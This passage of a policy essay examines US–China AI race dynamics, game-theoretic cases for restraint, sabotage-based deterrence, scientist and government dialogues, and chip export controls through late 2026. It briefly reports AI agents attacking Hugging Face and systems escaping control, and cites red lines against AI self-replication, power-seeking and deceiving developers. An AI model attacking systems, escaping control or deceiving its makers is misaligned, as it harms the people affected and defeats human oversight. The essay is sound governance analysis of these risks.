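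Neither country can be certain what the other will do. Let p be the chance that China holds back. The United States then expects a score of 10p from holding back, and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better if 10p > 1 + p, so p must be above one ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman make the same point in general terms, saying that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement.

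The result depends heavily on the scores. Supporters of the entente would score a lone American victory above 2, and if they scored it above 10, racing would be better whatever China did. The score for being left behind also matters. Katzke and Futerman put it only one point below a race between both countries, although they say elsewhere that a state regards being at an enemy's mercy as the worst outcome. If being left behind scores −20, holding back gives 10p − 20(1 − p), and p has to exceed 21/29, or about 72%, for holding back to be better than racing. An agreement might still be possible, but inspectors would have to be much better at detecting cheating.

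Katzke and Futerman were optimistic about inspection. They drew on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and when the technology is not built into the rest of the economy. Inspectors can then see what they need without learning other secrets. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project would meet both because it would need enormous, recognisable data centres. But the leading companies train their most advanced models for ordinary customers and use the same models to speed up AI research, so a data centre used to train the next commercial model may look very much like one used to build superintelligence.

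*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) continues this line of argument, using a mathematical model to explain why self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. One of its seven authors, Anthony Aguirre, co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark.

### Is there a race, and does it have an end?

Everyone discussed so far had assumed that China was racing or soon would be. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned with Stephen Cave in 2018 that race rhetoric was itself dangerous, argued in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the supposed US–China race to superintelligence was more rhetoric than reality.

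*Situational Awareness* itself gives this view some support. Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, which implies that in mid-2024 it had not. He was predicting a race, and such a prediction can help cause one. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, made this objection, arguing that treating AI as a national security contest makes the dangerous world he described more likely.

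The objection is fair, but it does not settle what an American official should do. Chinese leaders might start racing for their own reasons, and the official might not find out until later. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a country is racing to superintelligence or just building a large AI industry. Still, if there is less evidence that China is racing, America can expect to gain less by taking risks to win.

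Helen Toner raised a different doubt, about whether the competition must have a final winner. Two countries can compete for decades over trade or influence without either winning for good. In her 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that some people in Washington took winning to mean building a system that China could not match, while others took it to mean having enough computing power throughout the economy to make America richer and stronger. Chhabra similarly told ChinaTalk that there were separate races to build the best AI, spread it around the world, and put it to use. Only the first could plausibly end with one side too far ahead for the other ever to catch up.

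Even that depends on AI advancing suddenly. Katzke and Futerman noted that if AI spreads through the economy gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other countries can probably keep up militarily, citing work by Ding and Dafoe on how electricity changed armies. In that case a lead of a few months is worth having but not worth a serious risk of catastrophe. If progress is sudden enough for a country to win the race outright, the lead matters much more, but so do the dangers of rushing.

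### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published a third proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that neither country could safely try to dominate the other with superintelligence, because its rival would sabotage the attempt.

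Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival getting close to a decisive advantage could first spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, for example by damaging its computers or power supply. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres. Neither government would try to gain such an advantage, because each would expect the other to respond this way. They thought the leading AI powers were already in this situation. They wanted governments to make the threat clearer, and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states while continuing to compete in ordinary military and commercial uses.

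The strategy's advantage over a treaty is that neither government needs to believe the other's promises. It also takes seriously China's incentive to attack American data centres rather than lose the race, which Aschenbrenner had mentioned only in a footnote. If China would act on that incentive, an American plan to win has to account for the attack.

The main objection is that nobody knows what would trigger the sabotage. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but the sabotage would have to come before the superintelligence existed, based on one government's guess about another country's research progress. If the decisive leap takes three months and spies can date a rival's progress only to within six months, a government that waits to be sure will probably act too late, while one that acts early may bomb a data centre that was training a new chatbot. David Abecassis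 of MIRI, one of the critics cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set out changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

Gradual progress makes it harder for a rival to know when to intervene. By September 2026 Amodei believed AI was already speeding up its own development, but no single event had shown that it was time to act. Two governments may be able to enforce a limit with threats if they have agreed on it and can check compliance. Without an agreed limit, each would have to guess what the other will tolerate.

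### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Safety researchers had worried for years about repeating Szilard's letter to Roosevelt, which helped lead to the original Manhattan Project and the first atomic bombs.

The recommendation did not bind Congress. Katzke and Futerman wrote a month later that the idea of racing to superintelligence was gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Most people in Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a crash programme to build superintelligence.

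On the Effective Altruism Forum, people discussed whether their movement was to blame. One participant had thought it rather self-important to worry that talking about AI's power could cause an arms race, because defence leaders would never listen to "random internet charity nerds". *Situational Awareness* changed this person's mind. Others doubted that Aschenbrenner's essays counted as the movement's work. He had been close to effective altruism but had since left for OpenAI and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, and many effective altruists had criticised the essays.

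Some thought the commission had listened selectively, accepting that AGI would be immensely powerful but ignoring the warning that came with it. Most effective altruists who worked on AI safety opposed arms races and worried chiefly about AI that people could not control, so a commission that had taken their advice would not have recommended a race. One commenter searched the commission's list of testimony for groups connected with the movement and found only two submissions, both from CSET. The commenter skimmed them and found no clear support for or opposition to an arms race in either.

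Others thought the movement's policy staff had become more hawkish than its ordinary members. They argued that in Washington it is risky to say both that AI will be enormously powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China to it, so people who worked there might have changed their minds, or at least stopped objecting. Another participant replied that CSET had done the opposite in its early years, by correcting exaggerated claims about Chinese AI. The discussion then turned to export controls, which one side considered hostile to China and the other considered a way to slow China down without speeding America up.

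A third possibility was that the commission had come late to an older opinion. One commenter remembered arguments for beating China as mainstream among effective altruists just before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and quoted an old post in which Scott Alexander asked whether people would rather have superintelligence built by OpenAI in 2040, by Facebook in 2044 or by China in 2048. An official could easily read that as a reason to hurry, although Alexander also conceded that a treaty with China might be easier than solving alignment.

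These explanations are compatible, and the participants mostly relied on their own impressions. The list of testimony is the only evidence anyone could check, and it gives no sign of a campaign by effective altruists for a Manhattan Project. But the recommendation repeated the most exciting part of what safety researchers had been saying and left out their fear of losing control of AI. The commission needed little encouragement to do this because its subject is rivalry with China.

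In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark later argued that the safety community had split over racing. A forum member who discussed the post thought most of the money, power and influence in effective altruism was on the side that wanted to "race to superintelligence 'safely'", but offered this as a personal conclusion and asked for counterexamples. If the conclusion is right, ordinary effective altruists could sincerely oppose a race that the movement's most influential people were helping to run.

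### When racing would pay

One participant in the discussion of the commission argued that promoting an arms race was wrong even if there was only a 5% chance that alignment was hard. Another replied that some people considered an AI loyal to the Chinese government about as bad as one that nobody controlled, so for them a 5% risk could be worth taking to prevent a more likely one. The first participant thought this was a mistake, because China's values presumably include people being alive and mostly having good lives.

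A simple calculation shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose racing raises the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 5 percentage points, and lowers the chance that China gets to superintelligence first by 20. If the catastrophe has a cost of M and a Chinese victory a cost of C, racing pays only if

0.20 × C > 0.05 × M, which simplifies to C > M/4.

To justify racing, a Chinese victory would have to be at least a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who expects permanent tyranny might easily think it would be, but someone who expects a rich, authoritarian superpower that leaves most other countries alone probably would not, if the alternative is human extinction.

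Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Racing raises the risk of misaligned AI by | Racing lowers the chance that China is first by | A Chinese victory must be at least this bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20 points | A quarter as bad as misaligned AI |
| 10 points | 20 points | Half as bad |
| 5 points | 5 points | Equally bad |
| 30 points | 20 points | One and a half times as bad |

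The figures in the second row come from an example that Katzke and Futerman used to explain why a government might race despite a risk to humanity. In their example, the government considered falling under China's power as bad as losing control of AI, so it raced. The last row is closer to Tegmark's view. If misaligned AI kills everyone, it is hard to imagine a Chinese victory being one and a half times as bad, so racing would never be worth the risk.

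The calculation leaves out the risk of war. If racing also added 2 percentage points to the chance of a war half as bad as the AI catastrophe, that would count as 1 more point of risk, and the threshold in the first row would rise from 25% to 30%.

It also assumes that America's decision does not affect whether China races. If an American crash programme persuades China to start its own, the chance that China gets there first may fall by 5 points rather than 20, or even rise. Aschenbrenner expected China to race whatever America did, so he could count most of the 20-point reduction as a benefit of racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Tegmark thought American behaviour would influence whether China raced. If so, much of what America would gain by racing is protection from a competitor that its own programme helped to create.

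## Dialogue with Chinese researchers and officials, 2018–2026

If American behaviour affects whether China races, it matters what Chinese scientists and officials hear from Americans, and from whom. In 2018, 80,000 Hours began recommending that a few of its readers become China specialists who would learn the language, live in the country and help Chinese and Western organisations work together on catastrophic risks. Only a handful of people in the field, such as Ding and Toner, could do this at the time.

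In 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two other colleagues published *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. They argued that mistrust between East Asia and the West owes more to misunderstanding, and less to fundamental disagreement, than people often suppose. For example, Western writers had often described China's "social credit" schemes as a single score for every citizen, though no such national score existed. They also argued that countries can agree on a practical rule without sharing the values behind it, and recommended translating important documents and exchanging researchers.

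Toner gave 80,000 Hours another example of how easily one side can misread the other. Chinese uses the same term for AGI and more ordinary general-purpose AI, so a Chinese plan to develop useful software can look in translation like a plan to build a machine that does any human job.

Better translation can correct a mistake like that, but it can do much less when the two countries' interests conflict, as they do over the chip controls. A Chinese official who understands the controls perfectly has more reason to object to them.

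### Concordia AI

Brian Tse has been one of the main links between the two communities. In *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he describes studying at Tsinghua University in Beijing, joining the Centre for the Governance of AI as a policy affiliate, and advising OpenAI around 2019 on how to release its early language models. He then worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. Around the same time he founded Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise in Beijing.

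Concordia sits on committees that write China's national AI standards, advises government bodies, and helps Chinese companies write safety policies. It worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory to produce what Concordia calls China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. Its staff also helped test more than 20 models for seven kinds of risk. Concordia brings Chinese and foreign experts together at conferences in China and Singapore.

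A 2025 report on Chinese AI safety counted about 31 groups that had published at least a few papers on the subject. The field has clearly grown since Ding's 2018 report, but the number of groups gives little idea of how much notice companies such as DeepSeek take of them.

Tse thinks technology companies and policymakers are closer to each other in China than in the United States. This closeness could make an organisation like his unusually useful, because an idea that a standards committee accepts may soon reach the companies. It also gives him reasons to describe Chinese policy favourably. Toner, who has no such reasons, partly agrees. She sees little evidence that China's leaders are pursuing AGI as the leading American companies are, though she thinks DeepSeek believes in it.

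### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known Track 2 meetings on catastrophic risk are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened them. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Participants signed a statement at each of the first four meetings.

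| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | AI developers should spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | Governments should prepare together for AI emergencies, and developers should show that their systems are safe |
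| Shanghai, July 2025 | Countries should agree on limits they can verify, and developers should give safety assurances |

Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed the Beijing statement alongside Bengio, Russell and Yao. The statements are not binding, since the signatories were mostly scientists and none could commit a government. But some of China's most eminent computer scientists had signed them by 2024, which is good evidence that prominent Chinese researchers worried about AI catastrophe. Effective altruists had argued over that point in 2022, when one of them knew of no major Chinese group with that concern.

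Evidence that anyone has used the scientists' statements is harder to find. Tse's 2025 suggestions for cooperation included shared red lines and joint preparation for emergencies, both of which the scientists had already proposed. In 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, a small part of what the scientists had proposed in the Venice statement. Nothing public shows that officials got the idea from the scientists, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that July had given them a more obvious reason to agree.

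### Official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva the following May. Chhabra, who had helped design the Biden administration's technology strategy, co-led the American delegation.

Toner told 80,000 Hours that the United States sent some of its best AI policy people, ready for a detailed conversation, while China sent diplomats who specialised in dealing with Americans and "knew almost nothing about AI". She thought the meeting went neither terribly nor very well. She suspected that China might want such talks mainly because they made it look like a great power, in which case the talks would do little to reduce risk.

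The mismatch could also have arisen because a government that thinks its rival is trying to cripple its AI industry may prefer not to send its AI experts to explain what they know. China's foreign ministry said after the meeting that it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, so the controls clearly concerned it, but they may not have influenced its choice of delegates.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). This was the most concrete result of official talks under Biden. It was also an easy promise, because neither leader had much to gain from letting a machine decide, and the agreement included no inspections.

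American diplomats have reason to be wary of promises that nobody can check. Toner's example was a 2015 deal in which Xi agreed to stop Chinese spies from stealing American companies' trade secrets. She said the consensus was that the theft stopped for only a few months. The nuclear promise should last longer, since breaking it would bring China no comparable profit.

Economic officials led the talks when they resumed under President Trump. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng headed the September 2026 discussion, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the discussion took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. By "first", the ministry means the first under that mechanism, since the Geneva meeting took place more than two years earlier.

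A few days later Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They match closely, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where China wrote "AI". Trump claimed that Xi liked the name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The disagreement was harmless, but it could confuse people who use "superintelligence" to mean something far beyond today's systems.

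Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the two governments can use the channel, each must make its own companies report serious incidents, and they must then agree how bad an incident has to be before one warns the other. Both will probably also need technical staff to handle the reports. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

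A warning may also reveal useful details about the sender's most advanced systems, such as what they can do and how they escaped control. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the governments protected sensitive information. A company might be reluctant to report an accident if it expected the details to reach Beijing.

Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda in November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russia's state news agency Sputnik. That would be closer to what safety researchers want than a hotline, which helps only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), also proposed pre-release duties for developers as the next topic. China already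 requires testing before companies release AI products to consumers, so its officials would have experience to share.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which goes well beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's summary said more generally that AI should remain under human control. Centrum.cz points out that the Americans had not explained how much involvement was enough. Requiring a commander to confirm each strike would restrict an army much more than requiring approval only for the whole operation.

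The governments also have different long-term goals for the dialogue. China's foreign ministry said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". McGuire, the former official who had defended export controls before Congress, thought relations between the two countries might not allow much more than the September results.

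The next round was due on 27 November, and it is not clear whether it took place.

### Should anyone call export controls AI safety?

Safety researchers who work on export controls sometimes assume that Chinese colleagues will approve of the controls. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab objected to this assumption in her essay "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". An American who works on the controls replied in Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, which sets out Qian's argument to dispute it.

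According to that reply, Qian described American researchers who told Chinese people about their work on export controls as if it were any other safety research, or expected them to support it. She asked why anyone would "so naturally think a person from China will help". She quoted a Chinese saying, "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on where they sit. She argued that Americans who treat the controls as part of AI safety damage that cause in China and make it harder to work together on other risks.

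Qian also argues in *Bridge or Border*, an article for The Wire China, that forcing scientists to choose between the United States and China leaves the world less able to withstand shared threats.

Silicon Ranch accepts most of her complaint about manners. It says researchers reason that everyone wants to avoid extinction, that spreading advanced AI makes extinction more likely, and that everyone should therefore support controls on its spread. It argues that this reasoning overlooks the fact that somebody still gets the chips. People may agree that few should control powerful AI but disagree about who. Because the controls create winners and losers, it says, Americans "absolutely should not expect" Chinese colleagues to help with them.

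Silicon Ranch argues that a policy can be political and also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It compares the controls to nuclear non-proliferation, which did not stop countries from cooperating on reactor safety or waste. It ranks controls combined with dialogue first, controls alone second, and dialogue alone last.

The nuclear comparison leaves out how nuclear controls came about. Most countries that gave up nuclear weapons did so by signing a treaty that promised them access to civilian nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. China has not signed any agreement giving the United States the right to decide which chips it can buy. China might accept limits as part of a bargain, but nobody has offered one.

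The two writers disagree less than their titles suggest. Whether the controls lower the risk of catastrophe depends on the general case for denying China chips, but Qian's advice about language can be right even if the controls do lower that risk. An American who calls the controls "AI safety" asks a Chinese colleague to choose between supporting a policy against her own country and seeming opposed to safety. "Chip controls" describes the policy without forcing that choice. An advocate loses little by using that name and can still explain how the controls might prevent a catastrophe.

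Silicon Ranch also concedes that preventing Chinese companies from developing frontier models hampers dialogue unnecessarily, because in its view current models are well short of dangerous. It suggests withholding the chips themselves but letting Chinese companies rent plenty of computing power, with checks for dangerous uses. By November 2026 American policy was almost the reverse, allowing some chip sales to China but restricting access to foreign data centres.

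### Can different organisations do each job?

Silicon Ranch's practical answer to Qian is a division of labour in which the US government and RAND can work on export controls, while METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Concordia work with Chinese companies. A Chinese engineer who distrusts the first group may still trust the second. The newsletter says some cooperation on companies' safety policies succeeded while the controls were in force. Concordia's work with the Shanghai AI Laboratory is consistent with this, but it was largely a project between two Chinese organisations, so it is limited evidence about whether Chinese researchers trust Americans.

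The separation is also incomplete, because safety research is a small field in which people change jobs and share funders. Tse was an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which also published work by Khan, the main author of CSET's case for equipment controls. CSET experts now advise on what the official dialogue could achieve. A suspicious Chinese official could easily conclude, with some justification, that the friendly and hostile organisations belong to the same network.

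Governments cannot divide the work in this way. Chhabra worked on the controls and then went to Geneva. Bessent leads the AI dialogue, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that his department helped draft the November 2026 restrictions. Chinese officials therefore have to discuss safety with the people who are restricting their chips, and it is unclear whether they will still attend.

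### What happened after each round of controls

| New controls | Other disputes at the time | What happened to official dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, chips and equipment | China had suspended many talks in August over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Biden and Xi met in November and restarted some talks; a Chinese balloon over America disrupted them in February |
| October 2023, wider chip limits | Both governments were trying to repair relations | A month later the leaders agreed to hold AI talks |
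| December 2024, high-bandwidth memory | Biden was about to leave office | China banned exports of several minerals to America; the next official AI talks came in 2026 |
| September 2025, companies half owned by listed firms | A trade war over tariffs | China expanded its controls on rare earths, then both sides suspended their measures in a truce |
| November 2026, access through foreign data centres | The truce was due to end in January | The leaders met three days later and promised more cooperation on AI |

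The chip controls did not make talks impossible. The two leaders agreed to the first official AI talks only a month after Washington tightened the controls. Pelosi's visit to Taiwan had a more immediate effect on dialogue than any chip rule in the table. When China retaliated against the controls, it mostly restricted mineral exports, which hurt American industry more than cancelling a meeting about AI would.

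The record also offers some support for Qian's side. There were no official AI talks for almost two years after the December 2024 rule, though the change of president explains part of that. The talks then resumed as part of a trade negotiation, in a year when Washington was allowing more chip sales. China may have agreed to discuss AI partly because it hoped for more chips. If so, relaxing the controls helped, and tightening them again could end the talks.

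The prospect of talks can also affect export controls. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* cites American reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen meeting. Asked about divisions in his administration, he said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". Supporters of strict controls therefore have their own reason to be uneasy about dialogue, as a president who wants a friendly summit may weaken controls to get one.

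### What Chinese scholars say

Several Chinese experts commented on the Shenzhen meeting, days after the new restrictions. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the two countries had to manage their differences over the rule to stop relations from getting worse, and he wanted concrete steps from the United States. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was more hopeful and urged officials on both sides to communicate more and carry out what their presidents had agreed.

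Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the summit the friendliest meeting between the two leaders that year but expected no real change in relations. "We need not harbour excessive illusions," he told Bloomberg. He thought the United States had already made a fundamental choice to compete with China.

A week earlier, an editorial in the state-run newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), had made the charge of hypocrisy, accusing Washington of calling for cooperation while restricting high-technology exports. The editorial still supported AI cooperation and called for more dialogue to prevent misuse.

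All of these people treated the controls as a grievance to raise in the talks, and none argued that China should stop talking about AI because of the controls. This fits Silicon Ranch's view better than it fits a strong reading of Qian's. But He and Wu were speaking to a newspaper that the Communist Party controls, when Beijing wanted a successful summit. All of them were also discussing relations between governments, while Qian was concerned with what happens between researchers, and we can learn little about that from officials' meetings.

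The harm she describes would also be hard for outsiders to see. A Chinese scientist who no longer trusts American colleagues can decline an invitation or say less at a workshop without explaining why. The controls also coincided with disputes over Taiwan, tariffs and spying, any of which might have had the same effect. Toner adds that China often uses its willingness to talk as leverage, because it knows Americans usually want meetings more. Its stated reason for cancelling a meeting may not be the real one.

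## 2025–2026: chip sales resume and safety groups ally with China hawks

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration extended its chip controls from China to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule put countries in three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country, including India, Poland and Saudi Arabia, got an allowance of roughly 50,000 advanced chips to last through 2027. Small orders did not count towards the allowance, and companies that met security conditions could apply to buy more.

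Officials wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most capable models, unless the developer had published them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, complained that the rule was almost 200 pages long and discouraged even close partners from using American technology. He quoted an article in which Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu argued that whoever spreads a technology fastest wins.

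In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) conceded that countries such as Mexico, Poland and Portugal probably belonged in the top tier, and that a simpler rule might have worked. But he noted that the partners most eager to buy were Gulf states with oil money and places such as Malaysia, where he thought chips were very likely to leak to China. Sacks thought America's advantage depended on how many countries used its technology, while Mowshowitz thought it depended on who had the chips.

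### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 processor for China to comply with the export limits the United States set in October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue. The fee made the policy harder to defend on security grounds, because giving the government a share of the revenue doesn't make the chips less useful to China's military.

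Trump then approved sales of the much more powerful H200 and asked for 25%, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). BIS set the formal terms in January 2026, including laboratory tests and a limit on volume. China still could not buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

The permission led to less trade than it might have. In August 2026, Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products that Washington had licensed (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). This suggests that few H200s had reached Chinese customers by July, and fits reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 to China. It still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

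Beijing's restrictions weaken arguments on both sides of the American debate. China is less likely to come to depend on Nvidia, because its government sees the danger and is turning away chips it badly needs. Approving H200 sales also probably did less to speed up Chinese AI than critics had feared. Exchanging chips for a safety agreement looks less promising too, since China may not concede much for chips it is already declining.

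### Why people who wanted to win favoured selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that selling to China helps the United States win. Developers who use Nvidia's chips also build on its software, so switching is hard. Under a ban, those customers and their money go to Huawei. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared this to a drug dealer's strategy of getting China hooked to gain power over it later.

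Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "we cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips" because China will build its own chip industry whatever America does. He argued that selling chips in the meantime only helps Chinese developers during the years when they need it most.

A former congressman sided with Huang in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026). In 1998 he had voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. He thought new chip restrictions would repeat the mistake, and pointed out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

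The satellite case shows that customers will leave a supplier whose government makes it unreliable, if they have an alternative. Buyers of AI chips mostly don't have one yet. Going by Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's 572,000 chips have about as much computing power as 340,000 Nvidia H100s, which is less than Nvidia produces in six days. A shortage of memory and good factories limits Huawei's output more than a lack of customers does. For the next few years, then, Nvidia's chips would mostly add to China's computing power rather than replace Huawei's. The former congressman's argument gets stronger if Huawei solves its production problems.

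Sacks and Huang could talk about a race with China and still want to sell it chips, because to them winning meant a larger share of the world's chip market. Many safety researchers wanted no race at all, but they opposed the sales because they hoped a longer American lead would leave time to slow down. China hawks opposed the sales because they did not want to arm a rival.

The dispute also split conservatives. In January 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, promoted a bill to let Congress review chip exports. The activist Laura Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and warned that if Democrats won the House, their leader Hakeem Jeffries could use it to approve sales to China. Sacks endorsed a post saying the bill would limit Trump's authority. Mast replied that his critics were repeating Nvidia's lobbying points. Democrats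 won the House that November, and Jeffries soon promised to work for tighter restrictions.

### Four bills

Officials had made all the major decisions about chips since 2022, so a new administration could reverse them. From 2025, supporters of strict controls tried to put those controls into law by attaching their bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

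| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Senators Banks (Republican) and Warren (Democrat) | Give American customers first call on advanced chips | Passed the Senate in October 2025; dropped from the final defence bill that December |
| Chip Security Act | Representatives Huizenga (Republican) and Foster (Democrat) | Require a way to track AI chips sold abroad | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
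| MATCH Act | Senators Ricketts (Republican) and Kim (Democrat) | Write equipment controls into law and press allies to match them | Cleared, with softer terms on repairs |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast in the House; Banks and Warren in the Senate | Block Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months | Cleared, with added limits on remote access |

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling abroad, as MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* explains. While chips were scarce, this would have worked much like a ban on exports to China, but it would also have sent the chips to American AI companies, helping them build faster. A China hawk can welcome both effects, but someone who wants to slow AI everywhere should have mixed feelings. Nvidia and the White House opposed the bill, and negotiators took it out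 of the defence package.

**The Chip Security Act** addresses smuggling. The version introduced in the House in May 2025 would have required exporters to equip covered chips with location verification and report any credible sign of diversion or tampering. Luke Muehlhauser had proposed chip tracking in 2023. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the required technology "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia weakened that objection at the end of November 2026, when it announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can track its processors.

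**The MATCH Act** is the closest of the four to what Saif Khan proposed at CSET in 2019, since it targets equipment, covers the older immersion scanners, and depends on allies. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, it would make today's equipment controls permanent, so no later president could remove them alone. It is also meant to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from servicing machines in China's advanced chip factories, which American toolmakers are already barred from doing. Khan and Carrick Flynn had expected Chinese factories to decline as their imported machines wore out, which will take much longer if the makers keep repairing them.

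The bill would also restrict whole companies rather than particular factories. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that legislators wanted to stop firms such as SMIC and Huawei from buying a machine for an old factory and moving it to an advanced one. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules. After that, the United States would apply its own law to their products, as it did with Huawei in 2020.

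The AI OVERWATCH Act began as a way for Congress to review exports. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–2 in January 2026. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the Commerce Department would have had to notify Congress 30 days before granting certain licences, and Congress could have blocked a licence by enacting a joint resolution. This was a weak check because the president could veto the resolution and would have had little reason to sign one against a sale his own officials had approved. The later version bans Blackwell-class chips outright for a limited time, which is much simpler to enforce.

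Writing controls into law makes it harder to negotiate an agreement with China. A president who can relax the chip or equipment controls can offer to do so in return for limits on dangerous AI. Under the MATCH Act he would have to persuade Congress first, and Chinese negotiators would know that he might fail. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology, warned that the act could also endanger the trade truce and lead China to restrict rare earths again.

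### Who supported the bills, and why they advanced

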